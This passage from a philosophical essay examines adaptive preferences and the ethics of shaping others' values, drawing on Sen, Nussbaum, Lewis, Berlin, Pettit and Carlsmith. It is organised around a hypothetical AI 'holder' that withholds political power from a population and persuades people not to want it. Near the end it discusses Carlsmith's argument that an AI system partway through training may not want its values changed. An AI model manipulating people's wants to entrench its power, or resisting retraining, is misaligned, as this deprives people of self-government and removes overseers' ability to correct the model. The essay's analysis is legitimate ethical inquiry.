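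The test also works for wants that were formed in a bad way. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now an adult, free of her parents, and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, even though her parents exploited her.

Whether the preference passes depends largely on what she has to know when she examines it. Almost any want would pass if a quick look were enough, and none would if she had to know everything about every alternative. Breakey expects well-informed adaptation to pass and mistaken adaptation to fail. He takes an example from the Stoic Epictetus, in which girls of fourteen notice that men value them only for pleasure and so place all their hopes in their appearance. They have adapted to the world as they see it, but they don't know about other ways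 to be happy, or how briefly this one is likely to last. People who got all their news from an AI holder could make the same kind of mistake.

### What the defence does not permit

The ancient advice is for people who face a limit, and it does not justify whoever imposed the limit. A woman who can't have a say in government may be wise to stop wanting one. But the AI holder's refusal is the only reason she can't have one, and the holder can't use her wisdom to justify that refusal. Breakey himself similarly thinks that adapted preferences give a person good reasons to accept or decline things on her own behalf, but don't justify her in deciding what opportunities other people should have. She need not use a vote she doesn't want, but it doesn't follow that her daughters should not have one.

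Epictetus also had a reason for limiting desire that counts against the holder. He taught that whoever can give or withhold what a person wants is her master, so to be free she must want nothing that depends on others. The holder would be teaching people to want entertainment and a flat, both of which it supplies and could take away. They would have fewer desires than before but would be no freer in Epictetus's sense.

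Some wants may also be impossible to remove. Breakey observes that people who are powerless in most of their lives tend to become helpless and passive, and remain unhappy. He cautiously suggests that control over some part of one's life may therefore be a need people can't adapt away. If so, a holder that denied people all control would leave them resigned, not content, and would fail even by the welfarist's standard. But a holder could leave people in charge of their homes and hobbies, and Breakey's suggestion doesn't show that they would also need political power.

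### Children and manufactured approval

The objection to how wants were formed is easiest to understand when someone previously wanted something else, as the adults in the managed population did. They had reasons for their earlier wants, and the holder bypassed those reasons. A newborn has no such reasons, and parents who raise her to enjoy a frugal life do not override any decision of hers. They also give her many of the standards by which she will later judge what they did.

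Colburn's condition can still apply to the adult she becomes, but by that condition the parents in Cheap Justice seem to have done nothing wrong. Suppose they taught her that a simple life is good and never mentioned that they had used up her share of the earth's resources. When she finds out, she may be furious with them and still like a simple life for the same reasons. Her parents hid their motive, but she always knew that she had learned the taste from them. Her want doesn't depend on a hidden explanation, so covert influence can't be what they did wrong.

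Zwarthoed, who treats autonomy as an end-state, asks instead whether the adult can now reject what she learned. This is a sensible question about an upbringing, but it concerns what the adult can do rather than how she came by her wants.

Bruckner's test faces the difficulty Zwarthoed raised, that clever educators can produce approval as well as wants. Friedman's obedient wife might well endorse her obedience if she examined it. Amy's case is easier because her parents wanted money, and nothing suggests that they meant to control what she would think of tennis at thirty.

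Bruckner's defenders could add that the approval itself must not result from covert influence. That would resolve the wife's case if her approval would collapse once she understood where it came from, but not the case of a holder whose pupils still approved after learning how they had been taught. A man could learn exactly how his schooling had led him to approve of a quiet life and still approve of the schooling, because it had also given him his standards for judging schools. Asking him to reconsider would not help much if he had no other standards to use.

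Everyone gets their first standards from other people, so we can't dismiss approval just because others helped to produce it. But most children also meet friends, teachers and strangers who disagree with their parents, which gives them something to compare their upbringing with. The holder could keep children from meeting such people. An adult in the managed population would at least have had earlier wishes about how her wants should change, which someone could consult, but a child whom the holder had raised from birth would have none.

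## The view that the wrong lies in what people are left with

Even if a child approves of everything an AI holder taught her, someone could still check whether she can read, is healthy, and could stand for office. Amartya Sen thinks facts like these are a better guide to how a person is doing than her own satisfaction.

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) describes well-being in terms of a person's capabilities, such as the ability to be well nourished, to avoid preventable illness, to read and write, to take part in the life of the community, and to appear in public without shame.

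He gives several reasons why people in bad circumstances might not seem dissatisfied. They may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or resigned to their fate. It is sensible for someone with few prospects to take pleasure in small things and want only what she can get, since this saves her from disappointment, but it doesn't make her any better fed.

Sen was writing about families in which women often got less food and medical care than men. Other researchers had observed that a typical woman in rural India might not understand a question about her personal welfare, or might answer it by describing her family's. Some of them concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen thought the women's outlook helped sustain the inequality, because a woman who thinks only of her family's welfare will not complain about her share of the food.

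Death rates do not depend on what people expect from life. Sen calculated that with Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women and China about 38 million more. Because these women were missing from the population, a satisfaction survey could not have included them.

### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

Sen also used a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. It is probably the survey Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum reports Sen's figures in *Women and Human Development*: 45.6% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

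The difference is striking, but it does not show how far the widows had adapted. Nussbaum infers their real condition from what was generally true of widows. Some of the difference may also have come from the widowers, since Nussbaum adds that people who are used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when they lose the person who looked after them. And the survey asked about health, not satisfaction. A widow could have wanted very much to be healthy without realising that she wasn't, and a subjective welfarist would then agree that she was badly off.

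The survey does show that a government can't safely use people's own reports to find out who needs help, because those reports would have led it to send its doctors to the widowers.

### What Jayamma did not ask for

Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of Sen's approach, describes meeting Jayamma, a woman in India who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity, but Jayamma did not protest about her wages or her marriage, because she thought nothing would change them. In Nussbaum's view, she did not even feel that anyone was wronging her.

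Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in a village with no reliable supply of clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme set out to make them more aware of their condition. Afterwards they began to protect their food from flies, and they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They also became much more discontented. A government that judged its work by how content people were might have counted the programme as a failure.

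Nussbaum thinks these women had to learn both that their situation was bad and that they had a right to a better one. Another woman, Vasanti, spent years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were bad, but took much longer to see them as a violation of her rights. An AI holder might not have to make people like their lack of influence if they saw it as unfortunate, like bad weather, and didn't believe that anyone owed them anything else.

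Elster would look at how these women came to want so little. Nussbaum replies that many people lower their hopes in the way he describes and are better for it. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop such ambitions because they can't achieve them, and they do so without planning to. By Elster's tests, their new wants are as suspect as Jayamma's. Nussbaum thinks the difference lies in what each person has stopped wanting, since people have a right to equal treatment at work but not to be a leading opera singer. To tell the cases apart, Elster would need a theory of which goods people have a right to.

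Nussbaum finds a closer parallel to the managed population in John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women*. Mill wrote that men wanted women's "sentiments" as well as their obedience, and had therefore "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose". Mill was a utilitarian, but she points out that he relied on ideas of liberty and equality to condemn the result.

### A floor under people's lives

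Nussbaum's own theory is a list of central capabilities that every government should guarantee to its citizens. They include being able to live a life of normal length, to play, and to live with concern for animals and plants.

Such a list sets minimums that shaping a person's preferences cannot lower. In Zwarthoed's bread example, the elders could raise satisfaction to the required level by changing preferences. With a list of capabilities, others have done their duty to a person only if she has at least the minimum they owe her of every capability on the list. If she needs seven pieces of bread a day to stay healthy, she will still need seven after her elders have taught her to be happy with five.

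The floor also stops a provider from making up for one lost kind of life with others that are cheaper to provide, which Zwarthoed's welfarist allows. If each capability has its own minimum, better entertainment can't make up for worse health. Bykvist's test gave the same score to a woman who got political influence and a woman whom the holder had talked out of wanting it, but the two would score differently on a list of capabilities that included taking part in politics.

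Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. Someone who could vote but prefers to stay at home is still above the minimum. Her list of capabilities also barely covers wants that cost more than the minimum, so parents may teach their children to enjoy cheap pleasures as long as the children could still be healthy, learn and take part in public life.

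This freedom not to use a capability can make a wrong hard to see. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains that a person may have a capability but believe it isn't really open to her, or that she ought not to use it. An observer who assumes she has chosen freely will then see nothing wrong. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that among the sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. An AI holder that restored elections once nobody cared about politics could likewise claim that people were above the floor.

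Nussbaum has a partial answer, because her list also includes practical reason, by which she means thinking critically about how to live. A holder that made people unable to question their indifference would leave them below the minimum for that capability. This is a better answer than a subjective welfarist can give, because it doesn't depend on whether people would be more satisfied if they questioned their wants. But it requires someone to judge how much critical thinking is enough.

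It also matters who writes the list. Robeyns warns that if a group chooses its own list democratically, people who have learned to expect little may leave off things they wrongly think they could never have. Nussbaum avoids this by deriving her list from a philosophical argument. But she also gives people's desires a limited role in supporting the list, because she thinks it implausible that good nutrition or equality at work could matter independently of what human beings want. A holder that changed everyone's desires would remove some of that support, and fewer people would see a reason to defend the floor even though the floor itself had not changed.

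### Plastic trees

In 1973, Martin Krieger asked in *Science* what was wrong with plastic trees, and guessed that very little was. In 1997, the philosopher Brian Barry imagined people who had learned to enjoy walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang overhead. He thought "something horrible would have happened to human beings" if they did not miss the real things. In *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, Zwarthoed tries to work out what would be horrible about this.

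Zwarthoed adds details to the story so that future people lack nothing else. Their ancestors have wiped out all plants and animals, but technology now does what ecosystems did, and everyone is at least as well off materially as today's Western middle class. They are also as satisfied as they would have been with living trees.

Barry considered requiring each generation to leave its successors the chance of what it regards as a good life. He rejected this because living people disagree about what a good life is, and because making the choice for later generations would be presumptuous and unfair. He suggested leaving their options open instead.

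This raises the question of how to compare one set of options with another. Counting the options would make the choice between brushing one's teeth before or after a shower as important as the choice of a career. It would also let a generation make up for each lost species with a new gadget. If a set is instead valued by the option people like best, those who have learned to like the only option they have would count as having lost nothing, which is the problem Barry started with.

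Zwarthoed turns to Raz's requirement that options be varied, which she also uses in her defence of cheap preferences. For Raz, options are varied enough if they let people exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise. These are capacities to move around, use the body and the senses, and engage the imagination, the affections and the mind. Because the drive is innate, elders could not lower this standard by raising their children differently.

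The people in Barry's world might still meet this requirement, because they could have gyms, computer games, art and mathematics. Zwarthoed therefore argues that options should allow people to develop these capacities fully, not just sufficiently. An autonomous person need not choose to do so, but she should be able to. Zwarthoed then has to show that living things help people develop in some way that nothing artificial could.

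She looks for evidence in psychology. In one study, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing in human-made surroundings. But an artificial place might have the same effect, or the effect might depend on already liking nature. She finds the research on learning more promising. A walker can easily tell what she controls, such as her route, from what she doesn't, such as the weather, while a job seeker often can't tell whether she failed through her own fault. Nature also doesn't judge people, and its variety gives children a great deal to name, classify, wonder at and fear.

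Zwarthoed acknowledges that this evidence is limited, because the studies compare people who have more contact with nature to people who have less, whereas in Barry's world nobody has any. She speculates that people may develop in a special way by dealing with complex things that other people did not design, but the case for preserving living nature on these grounds is still only a plausible hypothesis. If she is right, a managed population could lose something similar even if it kept its forests, because the holder would have designed most of what people read, watched and talked to.

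Zwarthoed makes a stronger point about seed banks. A generation could cut down the trees and store their seeds so that its successors could plant some. She doubts that this would leave them the same option as leaving the trees standing, because people who have never seen a tree may be less willing to spend resources on growing one. The point also applies to capabilities that nobody uses. A right to vote that no living person has seen anyone exercise is a little like a stored seed. If capabilities are real opportunities, an AI holder would have to do more to preserve this one than leave the right in the constitution.

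### Fair shares in a world without nature

Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, calls Barry's case the "Horrible World" and argues that John Rawls's theory of justice finds no injustice in it. Rawls assessed people's shares by primary goods, such as income and wealth, which are useful whatever a person wants to do with her life, so teaching people to want less does not reduce the share they should have. But he did not count rivers and forests as primary goods, because not everyone needs them and he did not want to favour some ways of life over others. People in the Horrible World could therefore have no rivers or forests and still have everything Rawls thought they were due.

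Clark also describes how fair decisions could lead towards such a world. Suppose citizens with a 100-acre forest vote to clear one acre for a factory and, the next year, another for a museum. They treat nobody unjustly, but they are unlikely ever to pull down the factory and replant the trees. If this continues until 50 acres are left, people who have never known a larger forest will think of 50 as normal, even though nobody has tried to change what they want.

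She herself thinks that respect for different ways of life requires preserving nature after all, since people can't design their own lives if the resources some lives require no longer exist. This view doesn't rely on Zwarthoed's uncertain psychological claims. But it could demand a great deal, and Zwarthoed thinks it unreasonable to expect each generation to secure every possible way of life, including those that only people in the past valued.

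### Deciding what is good for other people

Critics ask what right feminists such as Nussbaum have to tell other women what to want, and accuse them of brainwashing. The programme in Andhra Pradesh makes this charge hard to dismiss, because a more powerful party did set out to change what the women wanted. Nussbaum points out that the women were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. This does not answer the critics by itself, since people whom an AI holder had shaped successfully would be happy too. But the women had experienced both ways of living, and what they had learned about their health was true.

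In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that her approach avoids paternalism "to some extent" because governments would provide capabilities without making anyone use them. She admits that her idea of choice is itself an ideal, and that many people do not reason about their lives the way it requires.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development, suggested a more modest standard in 2011. On her definition, which LibreTexts quotes, an adaptive preference is one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that did not favour that flourishing, and that we do not think they would have formed in conditions that did. She leaves "basic flourishing" somewhat vague, and limits it to basics because people from different cultures agree more about those.

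Khader's definition fits a woman who accepts malnutrition because she has never known anything else. It less clearly fits the managed population, who have food, health care and comfortable homes. Cultures disagree about whether people need a say in government to flourish at a basic level, and Khader chose a basic standard to avoid such disagreements. The people in Barry's world might also be flourishing by this standard. A theory that assumes less about the good life has fewer grounds for objecting to what a rich and careful shaper takes away.

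Khader also warns of three mistakes outsiders make when looking for adaptive preferences. They may blame a woman's psychology when the real obstacle is her circumstances. They may overlook that she is making a trade-off, accepting one bad thing to avoid another. Or they may fail to recognise that people in another culture or class are flourishing. For instance, a visitor might pity a woman who has never wanted a career and not notice the respect and companionship she has in a large household.

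Khader therefore wants development workers to start by talking with people they suspect have adapted their wants to their circumstances, to find out how those wants affect their lives, and to look for a way forward with them. This is good advice for an aid worker in a village. It is harder to apply to people who have not been born, and an AI holder could not be trusted to lead such a conversation about wants it had instilled.

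### Whether the women had adapted at all

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that Nussbaum misreads her own examples. Baber takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, so a woman prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after proper thought and with all the relevant information, even if she has never longed for it or heard of it. On this account, the fox stopped craving the grapes but still preferred them, because he would have jumped for them if he could have reached them.

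In the same way, Baber thinks Jayamma would have taken a better job if anyone had offered her one. She reasonably believed that nobody would, and she preferred not to be miserable about it. Baber ranks her options like this:

| Jayamma's ranking | Her work | How she feels about it |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A better job | No frustration |
| Middle | Her current job | No frustration |
| Worst | Her current job | Frustration |

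Jayamma had the middle option and could not get a better one. A preference utilitarian can still explain why she was badly off, because she would have preferred the better job. Vasanti preferred beatings to homelessness, but she preferred a home without beatings to either. She left her husband when she learned that her family would take her back. The women of Andhra Pradesh learned that better conditions were possible and began to demand them.

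For Baber, a real change of preference looks more like what happened to the hostages in a Stockholm bank robbery in 1973. They became attached to their captors and did not take the chance to escape. One of them begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that her values had changed. Baber thinks such changes are rare. Robeyns similarly reports that in 2009 the development scholar David Clark found only limited evidence for adaptation, though she thinks it is real.

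Surveys seem to provide evidence against Baber. In 19 countries, a third or more of women agreed that a husband may sometimes beat his wife. Baber suspects that many of them were describing the local rules, not giving their own opinion. She notes that agreement among Nigerian women fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and thinks they may have learned that people elsewhere live by different rules. But the women's values may also have changed, and the percentages can't show which happened.

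Baber's reading of Jayamma seems at least as plausible as Nussbaum's, since people often stop complaining about things they would still change if they could. But it does not help a subjective welfarist much with the managed population. Suppose the holder offered people a real share of power after its twenty years of persuasion. If they took it, they had preferred it all along, and the holder had broken even the wording of its promise. If they understood the offer and refused it, as the hostages refused to escape, the holder would have changed their preferences. Baber would then have no further objection, because she values rationality and autonomy only as ways of getting people what they prefer.

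### Whether adaptation explains anything

A different challenge accepts that people adapt but denies that this explains what is wrong. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued along these lines in 2017. Two women might both be content with too little food. One never had enough and got used to hunger. The other grew up with plenty and took up a severe diet on a whim. If the first woman's preference is bad because it damages her health, so is the second woman's, although she did not adapt to anything. And Nussbaum's example of opera shows that a person can adapt without harm. Once we have said which goods people need, it seems to add nothing to say that someone has adapted to being without them.

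Nussbaum comes close to accepting this when she tells Elster that he needs a theory of central goods. Khader still gives adaptation a role, because two of her three conditions concern how a person formed her preference. These conditions may matter most for deciding what to do. The woman who has never had enough food may change her mind as soon as she gets some, while the dieter already knows what she is refusing. Sen cites adaptation as a reason not to trust people's reports of satisfaction. The challenge doesn't affect this point, because adaptation can be a good reason for distrust even if it isn't bad in itself.

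But if the challenge succeeds, it limits what a capability theorist can say about shaping. Suppose two AI holders refuse people a say in government, and one lets them go on resenting it while the other first teaches them not to mind. Both populations lack the same capability, so by the list alone both holders have done the same wrong, though many people would think the second had done a further wrong. A third holder could choose people's ambitions and tastes for them, and as long as it left everyone above every minimum, including the minimum for critical thought, a theory concerned only with what people are left with would give them no grounds for complaint.

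## The view that the wrong lies in the power of those who shape

If an AI holder chose people's ambitions for them, they could object that the holder had no right to do so, however well they lived. Lewis (1944) made the best-known version of this objection in *The Abolition of Man*. Its third and last lecture is about people who gain the power to decide what everyone after them will value.

### One age over all the others

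Lewis starts from the phrase "man's conquest of nature" and asks who holds the power it refers to. His examples are the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. Anyone with enough money can use them, but the people who make and sell them can refuse to supply them. Aeroplanes also drop bombs, and radios carry propaganda. He concludes that each new power over nature is a power that some people have over others. In a 2024 reply to Lewis, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this too sweeping, because a company that sells plane tickets gives its customers another option without dominating them. He still agrees that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

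Contraception also gives living people the power to decide whether later people exist and, through selective breeding, what they are like. Lewis argues that each generation has power over the next but also limits the power of the one before, by changing the world it inherited and dropping some traditions. Educators have often wanted more control than this allows. Locke thought children should have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry, and Lewis thanks "real mothers, real nurses, and (above all) real children" for resisting such plans.

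Lewis then supposes that the people of one age learn to shape others reliably, through selective breeding, conditioning before birth and a perfected psychology. Later generations could no longer undo this work in the usual way, because their ancestors would have decided what they wanted. They might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, who had already decided how they would use the machines. Even in the age that gained this power, most people would not share in it. A few hundred planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would rule over billions of people, most of them not yet born. Writers on AI now call a similar prospect value lock-in.

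Lewis doesn't think public ownership would solve the problem, since it would only move the power to a government or a majority. He also says he isn't complaining about abuses that better people would avoid, so his objection applies to a kind AI holder as well as a cruel one. The objection also connects this inquiry's two cases, because a holder that ran the schools would shape the next generation along with the living one.

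### Old birds and poultry-keepers

Parents and teachers have always tried to influence children's values. Lewis thinks the Conditioners would be different partly because they would have far more power, but mainly because earlier teachers were subject to the norms they taught. He calls these norms the Tao, Chinese for "the Way". He also uses the word for a belief he finds in Greek, Jewish, Christian, Hindu and Chinese thought, that some attitudes really fit the world and others don't. For example, Lewis did not enjoy the company of small children, but he regarded this as a defect in himself, like being tone deaf, because he believed that children really are delightful.

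Carlsmith retells Lewis's example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a value that applies to him as much as to the boy, and Lewis compares him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If he doesn't believe it and teaches it only because brave sons are useful, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

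The parents in Cheap Justice did not violate Colburn's condition in how they formed their children's wants. Lewis could still object that they did not submit to the standard they taught. If they had sincerely come to value a simple life and lived one, they would have been old birds in Lewis's sense, even if their children had ended up with the same tastes.

But sincere teachers can pass on bad norms. Friedman's obedient wife may have learned obedience from a mother who believed in it and practised it. Lewis does allow people to criticise a tradition from within. A reformer may show that one of its precepts conflicts with another that its defenders consider more basic, and someone could argue in this way that a wife's subjection is unjust. He compares such reformers to poets, who change a language out of love for it, and contrasts them with theorists who want to overhaul its spelling for convenience.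 He also thinks that only people brought up in the tradition can tell which changes are in its spirit. That gives much authority to people who are already comfortable in it, possibly including the wife's husband.

### What would guide the Conditioners

The Conditioners would know how to produce a conscience in other people, and would have to decide what kind to produce. Lewis argues that their own sense of duty couldn't guide them, because they would also be deciding whether people should keep having one. The same goes for any idea of what is good. They would be left with their impulses and would follow whichever was strongest.

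Some of these impulses might be kind. Lewis doesn't assume that the Conditioners would be bad people, and he says their subjects would not necessarily be unhappy. But he thinks the subjects' happiness would depend on luck, because the Conditioners would have no reason to encourage their own kind impulses over the others. He also doubts that anyone in history has stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it benevolently.

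Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, sets the Conditioners aside but takes up the puzzle about motives. He agrees that people can judge a change to their motives only by motives they already have, but adds that someone who understands her whole character and history has more to go on than a passing impulse. Carlsmith similarly argues that Conditioners who could make people love cruelty instead of joy could refuse to do so because they themselves love joy. People can hold a value now even if they could change it later, just as they can talk about dogs today even if they could redefine "dog" to mean cats.

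Carlsmith seems right about this, and his point removes Lewis's main reason for expecting the Conditioners to act on whims. The Conditioners could have stable and decent values, but their subjects would still depend on what those values happened to be and could not change them.

### Contentment and freedom

People can be unfree even when they have everything they want, as Berlin explains in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He compares the Stoic advice to give up desires we can't satisfy to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. He accepts that self-denial can be a source of serenity and strength, but doesn't see how it makes anyone freer.

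Berlin then considers a tyrant who conditions his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace a way of life he has invented for them. If freedom were the ability to do what one wishes, the tyrant would have liberated them, but Berlin thinks the tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom". Elster answered this puzzle by requiring that people be able to do otherwise, so a prisoner who no longer wants to leave is still unfree because the door is locked.

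Berlin wants a person's options to be open whether or not she wants to take them. Philip Pettit, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), argues that anyone who accepts this should also require that those options not depend on a more powerful person's good mood. Suppose a servant's master keeps the gate of the estate locked. The table shows three ways the servant might stop feeling shut in.

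| What changes | Can he do what he wants? | Is the gate open? | Can the master lock it at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stops wanting to leave | Yes | No | Yes |
| He flatters the master, who unlocks the gate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new law takes the key from the master | Yes | Yes | No |

Berlin's argument shows that the servant doesn't become free by losing the wish to leave. Pettit thinks he doesn't become free by flattering the master either, because in both cases he has adapted to the master's power and left it intact. On Pettit's view, the servant is free only when the master can no longer lock the gate at will.

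A defender of Berlin could agree that a servant does not become freer by ceasing to want to leave, but deny that the same is true of a servant who flatters his master into letting him go out. The flatterer can now leave, which he couldn't do before, while the other servant has gained no new option. So Pettit's conclusion does not follow as directly as he suggests. It is more persuasive over a longer period, because the flatterer has to keep watching his master's moods and can never say what he thinks of him.

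Suppose an AI holder taught the population it manages to be grateful to it, and then let them travel, speak and publish as they liked. Nobody would have to flatter it on purpose, and it would have no reason to interfere with them. Pettit would still call them unfree, because the holder could take these freedoms away whenever it chose.

That explanation puts the wrong in the power the holder had before it shaped anyone, so it doesn't yet show what shaping adds. Berlin sets out a Kantian argument that distinguishes a holder that only refuses people a say in government from one that also teaches them not to mind, which the earlier list of capabilities could not do. Kant wrote that "nobody may compel me to be happy in his own way", and Berlin explains that a reformer who moulds people for purposes they have not adopted treats them as objects without wills of their own, even if he does it for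 their benefit. A holder that only refuses people a say leaves them to judge the refusal for themselves, but teaching them not to mind interferes with that judgement too.

Kant's reason, as Berlin presents it, is almost the opposite of Lewis's. Lewis thinks conditioning is wrong because values do not depend on what anyone chooses, so nobody has the authority to invent them for others. Berlin's Kant thinks things have value because people freely choose them. Nothing then ranks above the people who choose, so a reformer can't justify overriding them by appealing to something higher. Someone who rejects the Tao could still object to the Conditioners for Kant's reason.

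The holder might reply that it has only brought out what people really wanted. Berlin was especially suspicious of this kind of claim. He thought that coercing a person for her own good could sometimes benefit her, but that this was very different from saying she isn't being coerced because her "real" self has agreed. Unlike an adult, a newborn can't contradict someone who speaks for her in this way. Berlin's complaint about shaping people "against their will" is also hard to apply to her, because she has no settled will yet.

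### Designers and the people they design

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, Jürgen Habermas considered people who are shaped before they have a will, specifically children whose parents choose their genes to give them particular traits or talents. He worried that a person who learned of such a choice might find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, and that she and her designer would not relate to each other as equals, as people in a free society should.

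Parents also try to give their children talents through upbringing. Habermas thought that children can respond to this, because parents express their expectations in words and actions, and a teenager can ask for reasons, argue and refuse. Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis, could tell them what she thought of it. A woman whose parents had selected her genes for tennis could be just as angry, but she could not revise their decision by arguing with them, and she could never choose their genes in turn. Habermas made an exception for genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that their child would agree to them.

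An obvious objection is that nobody chooses her own genes. A woman with an inherited talent for tennis has it whether her parents selected it or she got it by chance. Carlsmith makes a more general version of this point. Suppose you learned that some powerful being had created you because it knew you would end up with values that favoured your present goals. He thinks you would be just as free to quit your job or join the circus as you were before you found out, because your body, brain and surroundings would be the same.

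This is a good answer to the claim that a designed person is less able to choose. It is less effective against Habermas's claim about inequality, which concerns the relation between two people, because a designer, unlike chance, can look down on the person they designed or expect thanks. Carlsmith himself notes that domination needs an agent on each side, so influence from nature is less likely to create it than influence from other people.

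Habermas's contrast also applies to shaping that doesn't involve genes. An AI holder would work mostly through schools, news and conversation, which people can usually answer back to. But if the holder also gave people all their standards for judging it, its education would be closer to genetic design than to ordinary upbringing, even though it used only words. Remote generations can't demand an explanation from anyone for what they inherit, though they can reject it.

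### If there are moral truths

Carlsmith thinks Lewis doesn't distinguish between the case where there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, as Lewis believed there are, and the case where there are no such truths.

Carlsmith thinks that if there are moral truths, much of what Lewis says is right. Conditioners who did not believe in such truths might lose sight of them and turn humanity into something hollow or grotesque. Even if they acted rightly, they would see themselves as imposing their own preferences. A teacher who believed in moral truths could see herself as helping her pupils recognise something they were all answerable to. Carlsmith leans towards thinking there are no such truths, but he is unsure enough to want people to remain able to discover them. That would be a reason for an AI holder not to fix anyone's values permanently, even if it was confident it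 had chosen well.

He does not think that knowing the truth would entitle shapers to use whatever method they chose. A Christian can believe that Christianity is true and still oppose the Inquisition. In the same way, a holder that knew the true morality could wrong people by forcing it into their minds.

A holder might also wrongly believe that it knows the truth. It would meet Lewis's standard of sincerity and might live by its own teaching. But the people it shaped would have no independent way to check what it taught, and its confidence would make it less likely to look for mistakes. Lewis's old birds know how to fly, so they are an unhelpful model for teachers who may be wrong.

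### If there are none

Lewis thought that without objective values all rule over others would be tyranny. Carlsmith replies that this gives nobody a reason to believe in objective values and only makes their absence frightening. If no such values exist, a ruler's belief in them doesn't make his subjects any freer, and his false sense of legitimacy may make his tyranny harder to notice.

Lewis's claim would also condemn far more people than the Conditioners. If there are no moral truths, what the Roman father teaches his son about war comes from his own preferences, and the same is true of lessons in kindness. Friends and artists also change what people care about. If all such influence were tyranny, people could avoid tyranny only by withdrawing from most of human life.

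Carlsmith concedes to Lewis that someone who denies that there are moral truths can't easily explain how persuading a person to adopt new ultimate values differs from altering her mind to suit oneself. A cautious person might try to influence others only in ways they would endorse by their own standards, but this is hard to apply to young children, whose standards aren't yet settled. A father wondering whether to teach his daughter to share can't find out whether she is an egoist at heart, because there may be no fact of the matter yet. Carlsmith thinks adults are partly unformed in this way too.

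Carlsmith argues that shaping someone's values isn't always tyranny, because freedom isn't a fixed stock that one person uses up by influencing another. A son whose father taught him to be generous can still think about whether to give his money away and decide for himself, without anyone locking him up or threatening him. Carlsmith adds that Lewis overlooks the difference between changing an existing person's values and deciding which people will exist.

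This defence alone would excuse too much, since a man brainwashed by his captors could also think and choose afterwards. Carlsmith therefore adds some ordinary norms about influencing people who already exist. It matters whether they consented, whether they understood what they were getting into, and whether they could have refused. The method matters as well. He would be happy for someone to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly, although both would change his brain. He thinks people can hold such norms without believing that the universe endorses them, and he doesn't claim that his list is complete.

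By these norms, the AI holder's twenty-year programme would be wrong if people hadn't agreed to it and couldn't avoid it. So although Carlsmith rejects Lewis's general argument, he has grounds to agree with him about this case. His norms give less guidance about young children, who can't consent to any upbringing, so there he can appeal only to what parents owe children more generally.

Carlsmith allows some exceptions to the need for consent. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and a bystander can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind and disloyal to Hitler. Carlsmith thinks the bystander may fire it, since killing him would also be permissible. But the justification is that the man is about to commit murder, and a mere difference in values would not be enough. The bystander could not use the dart on a law-abiding neighbour whose strange passion was stacking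 boxes of paperclips in her own garden. A holder could perhaps use this argument to justify changing the values of people planning a massacre, but not those of people who wanted to vote.

### Training AI systems

Carlsmith wrote about Lewis because he saw a resemblance between the Conditioners and people who try to give AI systems good values. They treat values as something they can engineer, and if their systems became powerful enough, a small number of people might gain lasting influence over the values that guide the future.

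Developers shape AI systems too, and sometimes answer the charge of brainwashing by saying that they are creating a new mind with good values, not altering one that already had others. Carlsmith thinks this would be a fair answer if they could write a system correctly on the first attempt. In practice they train it by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network until the system behaves as they want. Partway through, the system might already have values of its own and not want them changed. If its interests matter morally, further training could resemble brainwashing.

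Carlsmith applies his reasoning about the dart to AI systems. Developers may be justified in changing the values of a system that would otherwise attack people, especially if they have no other safe and peaceful way to stop it. That justification does not cover continuing to change a system that already respects other people's boundaries, just to make it an ideal servant. His argument depends on AI systems having interests, which some people may doubt. Even so, developers have a power over these systems that no teacher has had over a child, because they can adjust a system directly and rerun the training if they dislike the result.

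### A shaper who is kind and answers to others

Benevolence alone does not answer Lewis or Pettit, because neither assumed that the powerful party would be unkind. Accountability is a more serious answer. Consider an elected government that runs a campaign to make smoking unattractive. The campaign changes what people want, and some smokers will resent it. But the government says openly what it is doing, its ministers are subject to the same rules and norms as everyone else, and voters can remove them if most people object. On Pettit's general view, power of this kind need not dominate people if they share control of it. An elected government can also have the legitimacy and proper authority that *Automatic Authorities* requires.

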